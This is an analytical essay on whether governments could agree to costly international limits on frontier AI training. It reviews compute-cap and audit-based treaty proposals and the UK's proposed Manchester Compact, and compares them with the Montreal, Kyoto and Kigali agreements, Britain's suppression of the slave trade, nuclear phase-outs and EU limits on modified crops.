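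The possibility of losing access helps enforcement. If a member receives access year by year, cheating puts the future benefits at risk, which raises v in the condition for a self-enforcing agreement. A single payment at the start would not have this effect. The agreement would still need inspections, since Iran belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency throughout its secret nuclear program.

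Several proposals would also share development. Scholefield and colleagues describe plans for a joint international laboratory that would build models too dangerous for companies or single states to develop. Members would forgo their own frontier projects but could share what the laboratory produced. This would reduce their fear of falling behind, but they would have to agree on who controlled the laboratory. Finke notes that such a project could become powerful compared with any single member, so it is unusual for governments to want one.

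### What recent proposals would require

Most proposed AI treaties limit the computing power used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, the rules begin at thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. One of the strictest proposals, by Tolga Bilge, would allow only a joint laboratory to train models above 10²³ operations and would ban everyone from exceeding 2.5 × 10²⁵. Companies could then no longer train a model with as much computing power as OpenAI's GPT-3, which was released in 2020 and took about 3 × 10²³ operations. The forgone benefit would grow with every improvement the ban prevented. Another proposal, for a framework convention, would prohibit models above an "unacceptable" level of risk until adequate safety and control methods exist. The parties would have to agree on what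 counts as adequate before that ban could end.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty instead. If development used more than a certain amount of computing power, auditors would examine the developer's models, security and management. A network of government AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. States would give up little unless the auditors found serious danger.

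This design could also make use of the disagreement over AI's dangers that ruins other deals. A government that considers AI safe would expect the audits to find nothing and to lose very little by joining, while one that considers AI dangerous would expect the audits to trigger a pause. Both could therefore sign the same treaty. But the tests are immature. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in wording can greatly affect a model's score, and that no test can certify a model as safe. Governments that disagreed about the dangers might therefore also disagree about what the results meant.

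In a July 2026 paper, Finke considers how a limit would end. He assumes that China and the members of NATO agree to cap the computing power used for training. The cap would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. Any member could leave with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken about that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

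The cap on computing power would cost less than a freeze, because developers could still improve their algorithms and data. One estimate is that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a given amount of computing power could do as much after five years as 243 times that amount can today. Progress would probably be slower under the cap, since researchers also need computing power to test new algorithms. But the cap would still gradually lose its effect, reducing both its cost and the safety it provided.

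A fixed term limits what each state gives up. By Fearon's reasoning, it should also shorten the bargaining, since a slightly better deal is less worth holding out for if it lasts only five years. But a fixed term makes cooperation harder to enforce near the end. In the earlier example, where cheating brings $40 billion a year and the agreement is worth $10 billion a year, cooperation under an agreement with no end date could hold even if cheating took four and a half years to detect. With only one year left in a fixed term, cheating would have to be detected within about ten weeks. The chance of an extension reduces this problem, because members would then have future cooperation to lose. Finke also warns that companies could spend the final years preparing for a burst of development, and that the expiry date would give lobbyists a date to target.

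The right to withdraw makes a treaty safer to join and easier to leave. None of the eight earlier agreements and treaty systems that Finke examined said what would have to be achieved before the treaty could end. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member could leave. The United States, for example, withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying it prevented the country from defending itself against new threats. Finke's proposal also starts from the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. If they did, b would be very large and many kinds of treaty would be possible. The White House's position in September 2026 reflected nothing close to that level of fear.

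Britain has proposed something much milder. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact," which Britain hopes to agree on during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of "bad actors." Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, a small form of benefit sharing.

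The announcement included no cap on computing power, no pause and no end date. Reporting and outside checks cost little compared with AI's expected benefits, so even governments that see only a modest risk might accept them. The United States has already obtained voluntary promises of outside evaluation from its largest AI companies. But Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both the United States and China, and Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report based on Politico's coverage, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a tight timetable among the obstacles. Britain is seeking this agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so it will be asking other countries for commitments that British law does not yet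 contain.

If many countries sign an agreement, that will be weak evidence that they would accept a costly limit. Fearon notes that when states doubt they can enforce a serious agreement, they may sign a vague one for political reasons or to structure later talks. The ozone treaties began similarly. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required research and cooperation but no cuts in CFCs, and the Montreal Protocol added the cuts two years later.

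How much the Compact would require depends mainly on how its first aim is interpreted. Under a loose interpretation, developers would only have to monitor their models and be able to switch them off. A strict interpretation could require them to stop training any model they could not show to be under human control, which might cost as much as a pause. The AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

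## Have societies given up technologies or trades of great economic value?

CFCs were worth too little to show whether governments can limit something valuable. Fossil fuels, the Atlantic slave trade, nuclear power and genetically modified crops are better tests, because giving them up risked larger losses. Governments have limited some of these far more than others, and the size of the loss explains only part of the difference.

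### Why the United States rejected Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrial countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5 percent below 1990 levels by 2008–2012. The American target was 7 percent. Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets. President Clinton's administration signed the treaty in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, saying it would cause "serious harm to the U.S. economy."

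Sunstein thinks the United States embraced Montreal and refused Kyoto because of what each seemed likely to cost and bring Americans. The Kyoto figures come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, whose work was influential at the time:

| Effects on the United States, in billions | Montreal (1985 dollars) | Kyoto (1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits if all parties comply | $3,575 | $12 |
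| Benefits if the United States acts alone | $1,373 | about $0 |
| Costs | $21 | $325 |

The Kyoto Protocol would have cost about 15 times as much as the Montreal Protocol and brought about 1/300 of the benefits. If Kyoto had brought the same benefits as Montreal, they would have been 11 times its cost. Its actual benefits would not have covered even Montreal's lower cost. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of high costs than people often suppose.

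The expected benefits were small because Kyoto would have done little to slow climate change. Nordhaus and Boyer calculated that it would reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, since it required modest cuts and left out the countries whose emissions were growing fastest. They also expected the United States to suffer less from warming than Europe or India.

The costs were disputed. Nordhaus and Boyer's estimates ranged from $91 billion to $852 billion, depending on how freely countries could trade emission permits. An early Clinton administration study predicted that the average family's energy bill would rise by $70 to $110 a year. An industry-funded study put the cost at $2,700 a year for the average household. Sunstein considers that figure wildly inflated but notes that it got a lot of publicity.

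Some countries that accepted the Kyoto Protocol gave up very little. Russia promised to keep its emissions at their 1990 level, but economic collapse had already cut them to 70 percent of that level. It could also expect to sell its spare permits.

### Did costs and benefits decide it?

Daniel Magraw, an environmental lawyer who worked in the US government for most of the 1990s, says in *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”* that no commonly accepted cost-benefit analysis played a strong role in American policy on the Kyoto Protocol. Congress was hostile to regulation, the Bush administration had close ties to the oil industry, and a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. Bush reportedly told one of Magraw's staff that he would not sign because "it wouldn't be cool."

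Magraw also notes that the US Senate never voted on the Kyoto Protocol, though many people believe it rejected the treaty. In 1997, before negotiators had finished the treaty, the Senate voted unanimously to oppose any agreement that would seriously harm the US economy or exempt developing countries.

His best evidence comes from a different treaty, the Law of the Sea convention, which the Senate had not approved even though the security establishment, industry, environmental groups and two presidents all supported it. If a treaty with so much support can fail, cost cannot be the only obstacle.

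The sociologist Reiner Grundmann similarly argues in *Ozone Histories of Convenience* (2012) that cost-benefit analysis was not decisive in the Montreal Protocol. He credits a coalition of scientists and officials who prevailed despite long resistance from the White House. The timing partly supports him. American negotiators were already asking for the near-elimination of CFCs when the Council of Economic Advisers submitted its study in May 1987, so the study cannot have created their position, though it helped them defend it inside the administration.

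Sunstein argues that senators had a rough sense that Kyoto would cost a lot and achieve little, not that they read economic models. This weaker claim is easier to defend but explains less, because almost any refusal can be attributed to a rough sense that something costs too much. He also acknowledges that he compares only two treaties. They differed in other ways that could explain the result. Magraw points out that the science of climate change was much less certain than that of ozone depletion, and that far more kinds of activity contribute to climate change.

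National totals can also hide who pays. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a comment on another of Sunstein's papers, gives the example of a carbon tax that replaces other taxes and doesn't harm growth. The industries that would pay the most could still block it. This fits the history of CFCs, where limits became much easier to pass once DuPont stopped opposing them.

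In *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Orszag and Dinan agree that perceived costs and benefits matter, but argue that Sunstein's figures give too little weight to catastrophic warming. In those figures, a 2 percent chance of losing a quarter of the world's income counts the same as a certain loss of 0.5 percent. But people who insure their houses willingly pay more than their average loss to avoid ruin. Orszag and Dinan suggest treating emission cuts as insurance, which could make a costly treaty look worthwhile even if the forecasts stayed the same.

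They also find a flaw in Sunstein's proposal to win over China with generous emission permits. If China could sell its spare permits, American companies would be among the buyers, so the treaty would become better for China but worse for the United States.

### Climate policy after costs fell

Sunstein predicted that the United States would ratify a climate treaty only if the perceived costs fell, the perceived benefits rose, or both. Clean energy did become cheaper, with the cost of solar power falling by more than 80 percent during the 2010s. Renewables now meet much of the growth in world energy demand. The European Union has agreed on a binding target of cutting emissions by 90 percent from 1990 levels by 2040.

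So far, renewable energy has mostly added to fossil fuels rather than replaced them. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were about 75 percent higher in 2024 than in 1990. Forecasts of warming by 2100 have fallen from 4°C or more in early scenarios to around 3°C, which is still dangerous.

American participation in climate agreements has depended more on which party holds the White House than on the price of solar panels. The United States joined the 2015 Paris Agreement under Obama, left under Trump and rejoined under Biden. It left again on January 27, 2026, a year after giving notice. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2025) records that notice. A month after leaving, it gave notice that it would also leave the 1992 climate convention, the parent treaty of Kyoto and Paris. That withdrawal takes effect on February 27, 2027, according to the United Nations' *United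 States of America* (2026).

The second withdrawal is hard to explain by cost, because the convention sets no binding limits on emissions and leaving it saves Americans very little. The United States was the first industrial country to ratify it, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean for climate*.

The decision may not last. The US government missed the November 2026 climate conference in Turkey, its second absence in a row. But *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (Volcovici, 2026) reports that American lawmakers, governors and former officials filled the venues after the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections and promised that the country would return to the Paris Agreement "with humility."

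### A climate limit that industry wanted

Trump rejected the Paris Agreement twice, yet in 2020 he signed a law to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are powerful greenhouse gases. Manufacturers had replaced CFCs with HFCs because HFCs do not destroy ozone. In 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut HFCs by more than 80 percent over the following three decades. This agreement, the Kigali Amendment, could prevent up to half a degree of warming by 2100. The US Senate approved it in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, and 172 countries had ratified it by January 2026.

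JMS Consulting and Inforum's *Economic Impacts of U.S. Ratification of the Kigali Amendment* (2018) found that American industries based on HFCs and related chemicals produced $205 billion a year in goods and services and employed 589,000 people, but that the chemicals themselves accounted for only $1.5 billion. Adjusted for inflation, that is about the same as American CFC sales before the Montreal Protocol. Most of the $205 billion came from making, distributing and installing equipment such as air conditioners, which can use other refrigerants.

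The companies that make this equipment wanted the limit. Yurek (2022), president of the industry's main trade group, told senators in *Hearing on the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* that American companies held patents on the next generation of refrigerants and wanted other countries to need them before those patents expired. From 2033, the treaty also bans trade with countries outside it, so American manufacturers could have lost export markets if the United States had refused to join.

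JMS Consulting and Inforum projected that U.S. ratification of the treaty limiting HFCs would add 33,000 manufacturing jobs and $12.5 billion a year in output by 2027. Two trade groups paid for the study, one of them the successor to the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which had fought limits on CFCs in the early 1980s. JMS and Inforum assumed that other countries would carry out the treaty whether or not the United States joined. Nearly all of the added output comes from $5 billion in extra exports and $6.5 billion in lower imports. The gain is therefore mostly business that American companies would take from foreign ones, so the projection is of little use for estimating what the world gives up by limiting HFCs.

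That loss is probably small. Yurek testified that refrigerant makes up less than 1 percent of the cost of a home air-conditioning system. In the early 1990s, forecasters expected the main HFC to sell for $4 to $12 a pound in the long run, not adjusted for inflation since then. It now sells for about $3. Yurek had good reason to play down the cost of a treaty his members wanted, but his account matches what happened with CFCs. Kigali shows that a president who dislikes climate treaties may accept a limit that the affected industry supports, but not that governments will give up something valuable.

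### Britain and the slave trade

Britain did give up something valuable. In the years before Parliament abolished the British slave trade in 1807, British ships carried 52 percent of the people transported across the Atlantic as slaves, and British colonies grew 55 percent of the world's sugar, mostly with slave labor. The country then spent sixty years trying to end the trade everywhere. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call this the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate what it cost Britain each year, on average, from 1808 to 1867:

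| Source of loss | Share of national income |
|---|---|
| The slave trade, including supplies sold to slave traders | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05% |

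Kaufmann and Pape give the total as 1.78 percent, although the items add up to 1.95 percent. The difference exactly equals the exports to West Africa, which may overlap with the supplies sold to slave traders. The estimate could also be too high because most of it is lost trade, and merchants who lost one trade could put their ships and money into another. To the extent that they did so, the forgone benefit was smaller than the lost trade.

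About 5,000 British people also died in the campaign, most of them sailors who died of disease while patrolling the West African coast. The campaign damaged relations with France, led to war scares with the United States and Spain, and caused a short war with Brazil.

Almost every part of British society paid something, including the middle-class Protestants who led the antislavery movement. Britain gained no noticeable wealth or power in return. Kaufmann and Pape report that scholars now reject some historians' earlier argument that Caribbean slavery was already in decline and that Britain gave up little by ending it.

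For decades, Britain's rivals took over the business it had abandoned. Sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly 25 percent in the 35 years after abolition, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. Slave traders avoided British patrols by sailing under other countries' flags, and between 1811 and 1850 they shipped an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic every decade. Opponents of an American limit on AI fear a similar outcome if the United States acts alone.

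Britain eventually ended most of the remaining slave trade by force. Under British pressure, Brazil began enforcing its ban on slave imports in 1850, and Cuba did the same in 1867. Kaufmann and Pape credit British efforts with eliminating about 80 percent of the trade. Britain needed the world's strongest navy to do this, and no country today has that kind of power over both the United States and China.

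Kaufmann and Pape found two reasons why Britain paid so much to help foreigners. Abolitionists were trying mainly to rid their own society of corruption, and ending the slave trade was one part of that program. Parliament was also closely contested, and when neither main faction could govern comfortably without the abolitionists' votes, one of them had to adopt their cause. Kaufmann and Pape call this bargain a "saintly logroll."

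Moral conviction also seems to have kept the policy going. The patrols were expensive, and some politicians tried to end them. *The British War on Slavery* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes Gwee and Tan's study of the votes on whether to continue the patrols. They found that moral opposition to the slave trade was the main reason for supporting them.

### Nuclear power and modified crops

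People can also reject a valuable technology out of fear, especially when they can get the same product another way. Austria finished building a nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf in the 1970s, but in 1978 voters rejected it by 50.5 to 49.5 percent. The plant never opened, so Austria lost nearly everything it had spent on it.

Germany gave up more when it phased out nuclear power, which supplied over a fifth of its electricity in 2010. That year, Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of the country's 17 reactors. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, the same government closed eight of them and set a deadline for the rest. It later agreed to pay the power companies about €2.4 billion in compensation. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, only a few months late, despite an energy crisis after Russia invaded Ukraine.

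Germany replaced the electricity from its reactors with power from coal, gas, wind, solar and imports, but air pollution and carbon emissions were higher than they would have been with the reactors running. France kept its reactors and gets about two-thirds of its electricity from them. Germany lost no military or technological race by closing its reactors, which made the choice easier than one about AI would be.

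The European Union also restricted genetically modified crops. It approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004, and more than half its members later banned farmers from growing them. Seed companies lost sales and some farmers missed out on higher yields, but most shoppers would barely have noticed a difference in food prices. Europe also continued to import modified soybeans to feed its livestock. It therefore limited growing modified crops at home but kept much of the benefit of using them, much as a country might stop training new AI models but keep using existing ones.

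### What high cost does to a limit

Cost does not reliably predict which of these limits societies accepted. Spread over sixty years at a 4 percent discount rate, Kyoto's expected $325 billion cost comes to about $14 billion a year, or 0.24 percent of US GDP in 1990. By Kaufmann and Pape's estimate, Britain paid more than seven times as large a share of its income to suppress the slave trade. Even if half of their estimate were trade that merchants replaced, Britain would still have paid over three times the share of income that the United States refused to pay.

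Today, 1.78 percent of US GDP is almost $600 billion a year. A one-year delay in AI might cost less, roughly $330 billion a year, if better models would add 1 percentage point to annual growth. An indefinite freeze would become more expensive than the British campaign within two years, and its cost would keep growing.

Limits do seem to take longer when they are costly. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 13 years after Molina and Rowland's paper, and agreed to the Kigali Amendment seven years after the first proposal. Britain took sixty years to end the Atlantic slave trade. More than thirty years after countries signed the first climate convention, world emissions are still higher than they were then.

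Costly limits are probably also rarer, but we cannot judge how rare from a handful of cases. Kaufmann and Pape chose the British campaign because it was the most expensive example they could find. By comparison, they calculate that rich countries gave an average of only 0.23 percent of national income in foreign aid without commercial conditions between 1975 and 1996. Proposals that politicians dropped early as too expensive are also easy to overlook, because they left no treaties or votes to study. On the other hand, Britain expected no material gain from its campaign. A country that limited AI would be trying to protect its own people as well as others, which should make a high cost easier to accept.

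None of these cases closely resembles limiting a general-purpose technology. Fossil fuels come closest because nearly every industry depends on them, and they are also where governments have fallen furthest short of their aims. No country has given up electricity or computers. But most proposals to limit AI would leave existing models in use, so a closer parallel would be a country that kept its power stations and agreed not to build better ones for a time.
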